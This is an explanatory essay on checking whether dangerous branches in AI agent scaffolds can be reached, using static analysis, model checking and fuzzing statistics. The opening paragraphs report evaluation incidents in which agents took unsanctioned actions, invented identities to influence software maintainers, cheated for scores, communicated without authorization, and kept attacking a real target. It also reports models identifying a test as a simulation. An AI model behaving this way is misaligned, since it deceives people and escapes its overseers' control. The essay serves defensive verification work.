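AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it ran seven models 122 times on practice networks. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried unsuccessfully to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. No model escaped its sandbox. Because the internet access was deliberate, a mistakenly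 open connection can't be the whole explanation for how Mythos 5 behaves.

Anthropic has moved toward this view. By the end of August it was describing an operational security failure and two alignment problems, and in September it called the behavior misaligned. The revision makes Anthropic's own product look worse, which is a reason to take it seriously. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its incident, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates apply to real systems, because the models' outputs correctly identified the test as a simulation.

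In its August reports, OpenAI acknowledged faults in the models' behavior, including cheating for higher scores, persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and agents adopting one another's goals. It also acknowledged that it had not extended its product safeguards to these evaluations. In a test it built afterward, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. This makes faults in the model harder to distinguish from faults in its setup, because the same model can behave very differently depending on the program around it.

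Irregular still attributes its incident mainly to the set-up. It argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real.

The operational view is most useful for deciding what to fix first. Testers can check a connection before a run, whereas Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. But this advantage is largest when a path to the internet is already open. In OpenAI's case, a connection check before the run would have found no problem.

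## Proving that a branch cannot be reached

A connection test tries only a handful of requests, and OpenAI's agents got out with requests that no tester had tried. A proof that a branch cannot be reached has to cover every permitted request, including those nobody thought of. A computer can find such a proof in seconds for many branches. But no method works for every program, so how far a tool's "unreachable" result can be trusted depends on how its makers dealt with that limit.

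### Why no tool can always answer

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a yes-or-no question about what the program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks. The only exceptions are questions that have the same answer for every program. Rice's result therefore applies to whether a program ever prints a warning. It also applies to whether a program ever runs its dangerous branch, since that branch could be the part that prints the warning.

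For reachability, the argument is short. Suppose somebody had a perfect reachability checker. Take any program Q and put a branch after it:

```
run Q
dangerous_branch()
```

The branch runs exactly when Q finishes, so the checker would also determine whether any given program finishes. No procedure can do that for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The program would run forever if the result was "it finishes" and stop if the result was "it doesn't", so either result would be wrong.

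This rules out a method that works for all programs, but many particular programs are easy. For example, anyone can see when the guard in the 100-path function is true. A real computer also has finite memory, so a tool could in principle visit every possible state, but even one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² states, far too many to visit.

According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, an analysis can have only two of three properties: being automatic, always finishing and always being exact. Simon Fraser University's *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis* adds that analyzing a program without running it is impossible "only if answers must be perfect". Toolmakers therefore compromise in different ways. Some tools over-approximate, considering more behaviors than the program really has. Some search only up to a fixed limit. Others rely on a person to supply an idea that the tool can't find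 automatically.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of values instead of on the values themselves. A simple description is an interval. With n as the number of paths in a tool call, the analysis of `check` goes roughly like this:

1. Nothing limits the list at the start, so n lies in [0, ∞).
2. At the guard `n > 100`, the analysis keeps the part of the interval that satisfies the guard, which is [101, ∞). Something is left, so the branch may be reachable.
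3. On the other side of the guard, n lies in [0, 100], and the analysis carries this interval into the loop.
4. Where two routes through the code meet, it takes the smallest interval that covers both. It repeats each loop until the intervals stop changing, and stretches them if that would take too long.

If earlier code rejects lists with more than 100 items, the analysis starts with the interval [0, 100] instead. No length in that interval exceeds 100, so the guard's condition can never be true and the branch is unreachable.

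The conclusion is reliable because the descriptions only ever include too much:

> states the program can reach ⊆ states the analysis considers

A sound abstract interpreter computes a set of states that includes every state the program can reach. If no state in that set enters the branch, the analysis has proved the branch unreachable for every input and any number of steps, under the stated assumptions. If some state in the set does enter it, the branch might still be unreachable, because the set can include states that never occur. Suppose a tool always sends either one path or 300, and a branch handles lists of 101 to 200. The branch can't run, but the smallest interval covering both cases is [1, 300], which includes 101 to 200, so an interval analysis raises a false alarm. According to Møller's *Static Program Analysis*, the theory behind the method helps designers find where an analysis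 loses precision and whether they can recover it without giving up soundness.

The guarantee also requires the tool to model the whole programming language. Programs that load or generate code while they run are hard to model in advance, and a tool that ignores such code may miss a path to the branch.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution follows one route through the code at a time, with symbols in place of the inputs, and collects the conditions under which the program would take that route. In the running example, the route to an unchecked "allow" passes through the dangerous branch in `check` and then the unattended case in `decide`. With u for "the run is unattended", it collects these conditions:

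> n ≥ 0 ∧ n > 100 ∧ u = true

The tool passes the conditions to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them at once. One solution is n = 101 and u = true. An engineer can then build a list of 101 paths, run the scaffold unattended and watch it return "allow". This is a witness, and the run confirms the result without anyone having to trust the solver.

If earlier code rejects lists longer than 100 items, the route also includes the condition n ≤ 100. The conditions contradict each other, so the solver reports that no solution exists and the tool can rule out this route.

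The difficulty is the number of routes. The loop in `check` stops at the first forbidden path, so a list of n paths gives n + 1 routes, one for a first match at each position and one for no match. Lists of up to 100 paths therefore give 5,151 routes in total. If the loop recorded each match and continued, a list of exactly 100 paths would alone give 2¹⁰⁰. An "unreachable" result is a proof only if the tool has ruled out every route to the branch and the solver has settled every query. If the tool ran out of time, it has only failed to find a witness, which a hurried reader of the output could mistake for a proof.

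### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking covers many routes at once, but only up to a chosen length. Let Init describe the states in which the program can start, Step the way each state leads to the next, and Bad the states in which the dangerous branch runs. For a bound of k steps, the tool asks a solver whether this formula has a solution:

> Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

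A solution is a complete history of a program run that ends in the branch, so it is a witness that the branch can be reached. If there is no solution, the branch can't run within k steps.

A search that covers a fixed number of tool calls can't rule out that a later call will reach the branch. Suppose a scaffold gathers paths over several calls and checks them together. Each call adds at most ten paths, and the dangerous branch runs when the list has more than 100. After ten calls the list holds at most 100, so a search of ten calls finds nothing. The eleventh call can bring the list to 110, so a search of eleven calls finds a sequence that reaches the branch. The Therac-25 counter returned to zero only on every 256th pass, so a search of too few passes would have missed that return in the same way.

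This method therefore proves only that a branch cannot be reached within k steps. The proof is complete if the tool also shows that no run of the program lasts longer than k steps. Showing this is easy for a loop that runs a small, fixed number of times, but much harder for an agent that may make thousands of tool calls.

### Proof by invariant

An invariant removes the bound. Suppose the scaffold that gathers paths now has a cap:

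```
if length(pending) + length(new) <= 100:
    pending = pending + new
else:
    refuse the call
```

The proposed invariant, Inv, is "`pending` holds at most 100 paths". A proof has to establish three conditions, where Inv′ means that Inv holds after the step:

| Condition | In words | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Init ⟹ Inv | Inv is true at the start | The list starts empty |
| Inv ∧ Step ⟹ Inv′ | If Inv is true before a step, it is true afterward | A call either keeps the total at 100 or less, or changes nothing |
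| Inv ⟹ ¬Bad | Where Inv is true, the dangerous branch can't run | "At most 100" contradicts "more than 100" |

Since Inv is true at the start and every step preserves it, it is true after ten calls or ten million.

Checking the three conditions is usually much easier than finding Inv. A statement can be true of a program and still fail the middle condition. Suppose the programmer had instead made the scaffold add new paths whenever `pending` holds 90 or fewer, because each call brings at most ten. The list still never exceeds 100, but a solver checking the middle condition can start from a list of 90 paths and add a batch of 500, because Inv doesn't exclude such a batch, even though none exists. The stronger invariant "at most 100 paths pending, and at most ten in any batch" does exclude it.

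A failed proof attempt therefore doesn't show that the branch can be reached. The proof may only need a better invariant, which could come from a person, a search algorithm or, increasingly, an AI model.

A completed proof is stronger than a clean bounded search because it covers any number of steps. It is also easier to trust than an "unreachable" verdict that a complicated tool gives without a proof, since a second program can check the conditions without knowing how anyone found the invariant. Teams have used such proofs to verify whole permission engines. However, the proof applies only to Init and Step, which describe the program and its surroundings, possibly inaccurately.

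### The 100-path branch after a cap

Here is the original function again, with an upstream check in front of it:

```
function handle(call, deny_list, unattended):
    if length(file_paths_in(call)) > 100:
        return "deny"
    return decide(call, deny_list, unattended)
```

When `handle` calls `decide` and `decide` calls `check`, the list has at most 100 paths, so the guard in `check` is false. Any of the four methods can prove that the dangerous branch cannot be reached in this case.

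The proof covers only calls that come through `handle`. The remaining work is to show that every other route to `check` has the same limit. For each place c in the program that calls `check`, directly or through `decide`, somebody has to prove:

> the conditions on every route to c ⟹ length(paths) ≤ 100

The exceptions are likely to be in code that people rarely read. A routine that retries failed calls might invoke `decide` directly, on the assumption that the call has already passed the cap. A hook might change the arguments after `handle` has counted the paths, similar to the fault that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code 2.1.110. A tool with access to the whole program can list the callers automatically, except for those in add-ons that users install later.

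The proof can also fail inside `handle`, because it assumes that `handle` and `check` get the same list when each calls `file_paths_in`. If the function expands a request such as "every file in this folder", another program may add a file between the two calls, so that `handle` counts 100 paths and `check` counts 101. A verifier will miss this if it assumes that `file_paths_in` always returns the same list for the same request. Extracting the list once and passing it to `check` fixes the problem.

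If someone later lowers the limit in `check` to 50 to make it faster, lists of 51 to 100 paths will reach the dangerous branch again. A team that reruns the proof after every change will catch the problem immediately.

### How well the tools do

The best public measurements come from SV-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe the unreach-call property, which holds if a program never calls a given function. To test whether a branch can be reached, a developer can put a call to that function inside it. Each tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

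The scoring treats a wrong proof as the worst result.

| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Unreachable" | +2 | −32 |
| "Reachable" | +1 | −16 |

A tool scores zero if it gives no answer. If it is right with probability p, answering "unreachable" raises its expected score only when 2p − 32(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 94%. The threshold for "reachable" is the same. A team deciding whether to leave a dangerous branch in place might well want a higher probability than that.

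The main category for the property, C.ReachSafety, had 14,375 tasks in 2026. In 11,308 of them the function really was unreachable. The three medalists did as follows:

| Tool | Tasks solved | Correct but unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 365 | 2 | 0 |
| ESBMC-kind | 7,273 (51%) | 2,456 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 4,080 (28%) | 207 | 1 | 0 |

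Symbiotic took third place despite solving far fewer tasks because the score adjusts for differences in subcategory size. The ranking excludes tools that their developers no longer support, including VeriAbsL, which scored higher than the winner.

The "unconfirmed" column exists because a tool usually has to supply evidence for its answer. For "unreachable", the evidence is a file that can contain invariants, and a separate program, called a validator, has to confirm the answer. ESBMC-kind, which combines bounded model checking with induction, gave more correct answers in total than CPAchecker, but validators could not confirm a quarter of them.

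This precaution seems worthwhile. SV-COMP counted 42,807 such files for C.ReachSafety with a settled verdict, and 5,943 of them (14%) were wrong. The figure includes files from weak and abandoned tools, and validators decided many of the verdicts by vote. A wrong file doesn't prove that the function is reachable, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Even the highest-scoring validator in this category confirmed 17 files that it should have rejected.

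Results across all 36,402 C tasks, which also cover five other properties, are consistent with each method's strengths. Symbiotic, which relies heavily on symbolic execution, scored highest for finding violations. Goblint, an abstract interpreter, did not enter that ranking. It produced 10,364 confirmed proofs and no wrong ones, but these cover only 42% of the tasks in which the property held.

A tool can also raise so many false alarms that engineers would soon stop reading them. In one subcategory of 6,789 tasks, the function was unreachable every time, so the only possible wrong answer was a false alarm, which scored −16 points. The bug finder Infer, another entry without active support, scored −104,028 there (SV-COMP (2026)), so it must have raised more than 6,500 false alarms.

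The three medalists' record of no wrong proofs is impressive, but it is less reassuring for someone checking a scaffold. Teams can run their tools on the tasks during a training phase and fix the mistakes they find, so error rates on unfamiliar code are probably higher. Programs that do several things at once, as many scaffolds do, are also harder to check. In the contest's concurrency category, where unreachability is one of four properties, the top three tools gave three, one and 22 wrong proofs. The contest covers C, Java and a specialized verification format, but developers often write scaffolds in TypeScript, Python or Rust.

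Results on real software vary widely. The best tool earned 3,456 of 4,440 points on 2,318 unreach-call tasks from Linux device drivers. On 836 tasks from an Intel module that isolates virtual machines from the computer hosting them, the best score was 71 out of 1,014, and only three tools scored above zero. The Intel module is security software, so its purpose is arguably closer to that of a scaffold's guards.

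### Proofs from false assumptions

A proof with no mistakes can still mislead, because it depends on E, the environment assumptions. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. Suppose one engineer tells the tool that lists hold at most 100 paths, and another, working on a batch feature, tells it that lists hold at least 200. No environment satisfies both, so by the definition of reachability every branch in the program is unreachable, including the one that returns "deny", and the tool will report success. An easy safeguard is to also check a branch that certainly runs. If the tool reports that branch as unreachable, none of its results can be trusted.

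A more ordinary case involves types. TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations, which a compiler checks before the program runs. Programmers use it to prove that they have handled every case, as in this invented function:

```
type Risk = "low" | "high"

function needsApproval(risk: Risk): boolean {
    switch (risk) {
        case "low":  return false
        case "high": return true
        default:
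            const impossible: never = risk   // compiler: no value gets here
            return false                     // dangerous branch
    }
}
```

`never` is a type with no values. The compiler accepts the line only because the two cases above it cover every possible `Risk` value. If a colleague later adds "medium" to the type without adding a case for it, the compiler will report an error.

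The compiler then removes the types, so the JavaScript that runs doesn't check that `risk` is one of the two permitted words. If the value comes from a model's reply, it may be "medium", or "High" with a capital letter. Execution then enters the default case, the function returns `false`, and the scaffold runs the tool call without asking anyone. SEI's example of a C variable that holds a color outside its named values has the same structure, but there a programmer had to convert the number 123 on purpose, whereas a model can produce an unlisted word at any time.

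The compiler's analysis was correct for I, the set of permitted inputs, as the programmer had declared it, but the declaration was wrong. If the scaffold checks the value when the model's reply arrives and rejects anything outside the declared set, the declaration becomes true and the default case is unreachable.

### Safety checks that compilers removed

Compilers also look for unreachable code themselves, in order to delete it. This makes programs smaller and faster, and is harmless as long as the compiler's assumptions hold. A flaw in Linux in 2009 showed what happens when they don't. In simplified form, the code was:

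```
sk = tun->sk          // reads memory through the pointer tun
if tun is null:       // guard condition
    return error      // protective branch
```

The programmer had mistakenly used the pointer before checking whether it was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. Normally this would have been a mild bug. Using a null pointer would have stopped the process, and in the unusual cases where it didn't, the check would still have caught the problem.

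The C standard leaves the use of a null pointer undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Because the first line uses `tun`, gcc treated `tun` as non-null and removed the protective branch as dead code. MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009) records that this let local users gain extra privileges in Linux kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1, unless the kernel had been compiled with a gcc option that keeps such checks. Linux distributions moved to a fixed version, 2.6.30.2, within days. In the discussion under Arch Linux's *FS#15556* (2009), contributors disagreed about why gcc had dropped the check, so the reason was not obvious even to people examining the bug.

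In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) tested 12 well-known C and C++ compilers on six safety checks that depend on undefined behavior. Every compiler removed at least one check. The 2001 version of gcc removed one and the 2013 version removed five, so a check that worked when it was written could disappear years later when the compiler was upgraded. Lowering the optimization level is not a reliable defense, because a few compilers removed checks even at the lowest level.

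Programmers complained that compilers were changing the meaning of their code, and compiler writers replied that the code was broken and the standard allowed the removal. Wang and colleagues see merit in both positions. The programmers had broken the rules of C, but those rules are so subtle that programmers keep breaking them, and compilers need the same assumption for many harmless optimizations.

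Their solution was to warn people. They built a checker, Stack, that looks for code which is dead only because of the compiler's assumption. Let R(x) mean that input x reaches a piece of code, and U(x) that x makes the program do something undefined. Stack looks for code where:

> R(x) has a solution, but R(x) ∧ ¬U(x) has none

Code that fails the first part is dead anyway, and a compiler can safely remove it. Code that meets both parts runs only for inputs that the compiler assumes will never occur, and a safety check is the sort of code written for such inputs. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that Stack found, some in Linux and the Postgres database. Wang and colleagues estimate that 40% of the 8,575 Debian packages containing C or C++ code contain code that meets both parts.

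Most scaffolds use languages that leave much less behavior undefined than C does, but the operating systems beneath them are largely written in C. Stack's method can also be applied more widely, because an engineer who has proved a branch unreachable can drop one assumption from E at a time and run the solver again. For the 100-path function, dropping "a person answers every prompt" would show that the unchecked "allow" can be reached. The engineer would then know which assumption the claim depends on, and whom to tell before anyone runs the scaffold overnight.

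### Dead code as a sign of a mistake

A correct proof that a branch is dead can still be a sign of a bug, because somebody presumably wrote the branch to run. Xie and Engler, in *Using Redundancies to Find Errors*, tested this idea on 3.3 million lines of code from Linux, the operating system OpenBSD and the database PostgreSQL. They built five simple checkers for code that has no effect. The dead-code checker made 92 reports in Linux, which they judged to be 66 real errors and 26 false alarms. In OpenBSD it found 11 errors and raised four false alarms, and in PostgreSQL it found nothing.

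In some of Xie and Engler's examples, the useless code was meant to catch errors. One OpenBSD function returned −1 to signal an error. The calling code stored the result in a variable that can't hold negative numbers and then tested whether it was below zero. The test was always false, so the error handling never ran. Xie and Engler tried four compilers, and none gave a warning. In Linux, a programmer checked for failure by testing for a null pointer, but the function signaled failure in another way, so the check could never catch it.

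Xie and Engler also compared their findings with serious errors, such as deadlocks and missed security checks, that they had previously found in 2,055 Linux files. Of the files with at least one kind of redundant code, 39% also had a serious error, compared with 16% of the others. They attribute the link to confused programmers, who tend to make more than one mistake. File length may explain part of the link, since longer files have more room for mistakes of every kind and the comparison counts files, not lines.

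For the 100-path function, a dead-code report is expected once somebody has added the cap in `handle`. The same report before the cap existed would probably mean that `file_paths_in` was losing paths, and that the deny list was missing them too.

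## What fuzzing and testing can show about a branch never reached

A team that can't prove a dangerous branch unreachable can still run the program many times and check whether the branch ever runs. A single input that triggers the branch proves it reachable. The value of a million runs without a hit depends on how the tester chose the inputs and on whether the program will later receive inputs chosen in a similar way.

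### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and looking for failures. Lee and Böhme report in *When Should We Stop Testing?* that the OSS-Fuzz service had found 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 other bugs in 1,000 open-source projects by August 2023.

Most purely random inputs are nonsense that a program rejects at once. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets further by building on whatever has worked so far:

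```
pool = a few valid inputs
repeat until time runs out:
    parent = pick an input from pool
    child = parent with some random changes
    run the program on child and record which code ran
    if the program crashed:
        report child
    if child reached code that no earlier input reached:
        add child to pool
```

The last two lines let the fuzzer pass a series of checks one at a time, because an input that passes one check becomes the starting point for attempts on the next. Testers call this greybox fuzzing. A blackbox fuzzer omits those lines and generates every input the same way, which makes it weaker but much easier to analyze statistically.

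Suppose the fuzzer's pool for the 100-path function contains a tool call with a single path. A fuzzer guided only by plain code coverage would not keep a list of 60 paths, since the loop runs the same code for 60 paths as for two. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, also records roughly how often each piece of code ran, in bands such as 16 to 31 and 32 to 127. It would therefore keep a list of 32 paths, and doubling that list twice would take it past 100. This works only if the fuzzer's random changes include copying list entries. The tester must also let the fuzzer vary the `unattended` setting, because if it stays false, the dangerous branch runs but never leads to the unchecked "allow".

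### Conditions that random changes rarely satisfy

If a guard lets a branch run only when a 32-bit number in the input equals a particular constant, a random number has one chance in 4,294,967,296 of matching it. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, measured fuzzing speeds from about 19 inputs per second for one library to 7,000 for another. A random match takes a week on average at the higher speed and seven years at the lower.

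Coverage feedback doesn't help here, because a number that is almost right reaches no more code than one that is completely wrong. Fuzzers have several ways around this:

- They can split the comparison into four comparisons of one byte each. Each correct byte then counts as new code, and the fuzzer needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, provided it changes the right bytes.
- They can trace comparisons. The fuzzer records the two values that the program compared, finds one of them in the input and replaces it with the other. This often takes only a few runs, but it fails if the program first transforms the input, for example by computing a checksum.
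- They can pass the condition to a constraint solver, as symbolic execution does, and return to random changes once the solver has found a value.

Researchers have built many tools of this kind. *SoK* (2024), a review of how fuzzing studies evaluate their results, cites Matryoshka, which targets nested branches, and Intriguer, which combines fuzzing with constraint solving. Still, a fuzzer may never enter a branch because it can't satisfy a condition that ordinary users satisfy every day, such as providing a valid signature.

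### How rare a hit could still be

Let θ be the chance that a single run enters the branch. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives the usual bound by asking which θ would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

> (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 ⟹ nθ ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 ⟹ θ ≈ 3/n

If the true rate of reaching the branch were higher than 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance that n test runs would all miss it. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate.

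| Runs without a hit | 95% upper bound on the hit rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
| 13 billion | About 1 in 4.3 billion |

Even if a million test runs never reach the branch, a product that handles ten million tool calls a day could enter it 30 times a day.

The bound also applies only to one branch chosen in advance. A team that watches k branches and wants 95% confidence in all the bounds together needs a wider bound for each, −ln(0.05/k)/n, which is about 10/n for 1,000 branches. This correction can't be calculated without knowing how many different outcomes are possible. Painsky gives an alternative bound that doesn't depend on that number, for cases where each run has exactly one outcome. It is about 14/n for a million runs.

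Two examples show why the conditions behind the formula matter. In the first, a tester writes a generator that produces tool calls with one to 50 paths and runs the 100-path function on a million of them. The branch never runs, and the bound of 3 in a million is correct. The true rate for this generator is exactly zero, however long the test runs. But the test doesn't show what happens when a model sends 101 paths. The generator covers only part of I, the set of permitted inputs, and the inputs that reach the branch are in the other part.

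The second example uses real numbers, from the July 2026 review in which Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 23,500. If runs were independent and had that rate, the chance that a trial of 10,000 would show nothing is:

> (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 0.65

About two out of three such trials of 10,000 runs would have found no break-ins. A tester would have needed around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The 3/n bound would still have held, since 3 in 10,000 is about seven times the actual rate, but a reader would have been wrong to take "no incidents in 10,000 runs" to mean "this doesn't happen".

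The runs were not independent, though, because four of the six shared one scenario. If testers had drawn whole scenarios from the same records until they had about 7% of the runs, each of the three affected scenarios would have had a 7% chance of inclusion, assuming scenarios were of similar size. The chance of missing all three would have been about 80%. Even thousands of runs of one scenario, which test that scenario well, provide little evidence about new ones.

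### Estimating what a fuzzer has not yet seen

The 3/n rule uses only the number of runs. A better estimate can also use which code those runs reached. If a fuzzer is still reaching new code, it will probably reach more. Once it has reached the same code many times without reaching anything new, it has probably found most of what it can find.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing made this precise while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Count the things that have appeared exactly once in n observations, and call that number f₁. Then:

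> chance that the next observation is something new ≈ f₁/n

If 20 execution paths have each occurred exactly once in a million runs, the chance that the next run takes an unseen path is about 20 in a million.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this idea to software testing, using estimators from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rain forest have to estimate how many species they have missed, and a fuzzer samples a program's behavior in much the same way. Böhme writes that before this, a researcher who had fuzzed a program for a week and found nothing could not estimate the remaining risk. Böhme tested the estimators on six open-source programs, fuzzed for a combined 8.2 months, and found that they became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

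The estimate works as an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, through a chain of three quantities:

> residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

Residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers a bug testing has not yet found. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input reaches anything new, and the coverage rate is the expected number of new pieces of code reached per input. Good and Turing's formula, applied to pieces of code, estimates the coverage rate.

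That estimate can be far too high, because pieces of code tend to be reached together. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches more than 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They propose counting the runs that contain a piece of code seen only once, rather than counting the pieces, which gives 3 out of 100 in the example. The method comes from statisticians studying Chinese quatrains, where rare characters also tend to occur in the same line.

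On eight widely used programs, the median error of the new estimate was about a fifth of the old one's. The difference matters when deciding when to stop fuzzing. For the database SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after about six minutes of blackbox fuzzing. The new estimate reached that value after seven minutes and the old one after almost six hours. Both estimates still greatly overestimated the risk of actual bugs. In four programs with known crashes, the new estimate's error was between 38 and 348 times the true risk.

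Overestimating the risk wastes computer time, whereas underestimating it could lead a team to ship a dangerous branch. Greybox fuzzers are the strongest kind, but their statistics are the least reliable and can underestimate the risk. They change how they generate inputs as they learn, so early runs no longer represent later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) proposed corrections in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. When Lee and Böhme tested two of them, one gave values more than 2,000 times too low on average. The other was about 30 times too low, even with Lee and Böhme's improvement.

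*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, a 2014 paper on these estimators, cites a proof that no estimator of the unseen share can be accurate in relative terms for every possible distribution. Relative accuracy therefore requires some assumption about how rare the rare events are.

Researchers have also tried to estimate how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that existing estimates tend to be too low. They plan to test a proposed rule that an estimate becomes trustworthy once the number of pieces of code seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Nobody knows how much of a real program is reachable, so they will also generate artificial programs for which the amount is known.

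None of these refinements would help the tester whose generator can reach only 50 paths. Eventually the generator produces nothing new, f₁ falls toward zero, and every estimate correctly indicates that running this generator longer would reveal little more.

### The chance of reaching one particular branch

A developer worried about a dangerous branch cares about one place in the code. Lee and Böhme (2023), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis*, asked how well sampling can estimate the chance of reaching such a place. They used a formula attributed to Laplace, adjusted so that a branch with no hits still gets a positive estimate:

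> estimated chance = (hits + 2) / (runs + 4)

They compared sampling with two tools that use the source code to calculate the chance as the share of all inputs that satisfy the necessary conditions. The tools succeeded on 15 and 17 of 32 small Java programs, and had trouble with loops, text processing and some kinds of arithmetic. Sampling succeeded on all 32, in less than a second for all but one, because it only needs to run the program.

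"Succeeded" needs qualifying. In 12 of the programs, sampling never hit the target in two million runs, and the formula estimated the chance of reaching it at one in a million for each. Six of these targets were truly unreachable, and Lee and Böhme list the true chance for the other six as approximately zero. One of those six runs when a 32-bit number equals exactly 1,000, a chance of one in 4.3 billion, so the estimate is more than 4,000 times too high. That is still a good result for someone who wants to know how often a program will crash in normal use. But the formula gives the same estimate for a branch that can't run and a branch that runs whenever somebody types 1,000.

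Lee and Böhme also developed a version that takes the program's structure into account. A branch can run only when a test reaches its guard, so if the guard ran only three times in 1,000 tests, the branch has had three chances, not 1,000. The method starts from the nearest code that tests did reach and multiplies the estimated probabilities of the remaining steps to the branch.

Lee and Böhme tried their structure-aware estimator on ten larger programs of up to 44,686 lines, using a tenth of the runs that would normally be needed for one hit. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of eight, compared with 19 for Laplace's formula and about 260 for Good and Turing's. However, every target was a statement that earlier fuzzing had eventually reached, so the experiment could not show how the method performs on a branch that can never be reached. Lee and Böhme acknowledge that such estimators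 may give unreachable code a positive probability. They suggest using static analysis to rule that code out, which requires proving that it is unreachable.

### Agents that search for whatever works

All these figures apply to the distribution of inputs the tester used. An agent's inputs follow a different distribution, because it reads error messages, remembers what failed and tries something else, and it may keep going for hours.

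The gap can be written down. Let T(x) be the chance that the tester's generator produces input x, and A(x) the chance that the agent does. Suppose that for every x that enters the branch, A(x) is at most c times T(x). Then:

> agent's chance of entering the branch ≤ c × generator's chance

If a million test runs never reach the branch, and an agent is at most c = 100 times as likely as the generator to produce any input that does, the agent's chance of reaching it is at most 300 in a million per call, with 95% confidence. But nobody knows c, and it could be in the billions for an agent that has worked out which value a guard checks for. If the generator can't produce the input at all, as with the 50-path limit, T(x) is zero and no c is large enough.

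*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explicitly limits its estimate to an attacker "with similar or less resources" and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. That was a reasonable description of many attackers in 2018, but not of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which kept searching after ordinary requests had failed. Their message board also let one agent's success raise all the others' chances, so their attempts were no more independent than the four Anthropic runs.

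Methods for sequences of inputs have the same weakness. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (2025) presents a way to estimate, with a stated confidence, the chance that a system stays safe for a fixed number of steps. The calculation assumes that all input sequences are equally likely, although the method otherwise seems well suited to an agent that makes a series of tool calls.

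One partial answer is to sample from real use. Böhme's *Statistical Reasoning About Programs* describes analyzing programs as they run in production on millions of devices, where users supply the inputs instead of a generator. For a scaffold, a record of past tool calls would be a much better guide to ordinary behavior than invented path lists, but it would go out of date with the next model and contain few attacks. Testers can also instruct an agent to attack the guard and reach the branch, and give it plenty of time. If the agent fails, that is at least evidence that an attacker of about the same ability would fail too.

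### Coverage criteria

Fuzzing leaves it to chance which branches run. Structural coverage criteria instead list what a set of tests must exercise, and a tool reports what the tests missed. Statement coverage requires every line to run, while branch coverage requires every guard to be true at least once and false at least once.

Aviation goes further for software whose failure could be catastrophic. There DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which demands a demonstration that each part of a compound guard can change the result by itself. The guard in `decide` is `answer == "ask" and unattended`, and three tests are enough:

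| `answer == "ask"` | `unattended` | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | False |

The result changes between the top two rows, which differ only in `unattended`, and between the top and bottom rows, which differ only in `answer`. A guard with ten parts typically needs 11 tests of this kind, instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

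These criteria are useful for a branch believed impossible, because the branch shows up as a gap in the coverage report. To close the gap, an engineer must either write a test that enters the branch, which proves it reachable, or explain why no test can. Few teams outside regulated industries close every gap. Attanayake and colleagues describe full coverage as nearly impossible for real programs, since many of their parts can't run on any input. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* reports that static analysis often gives a highly inaccurate figure for how much can run. A report of 90% coverage therefore doesn't show whether the remaining tenth can run, and that tenth is likely to include error handlers.

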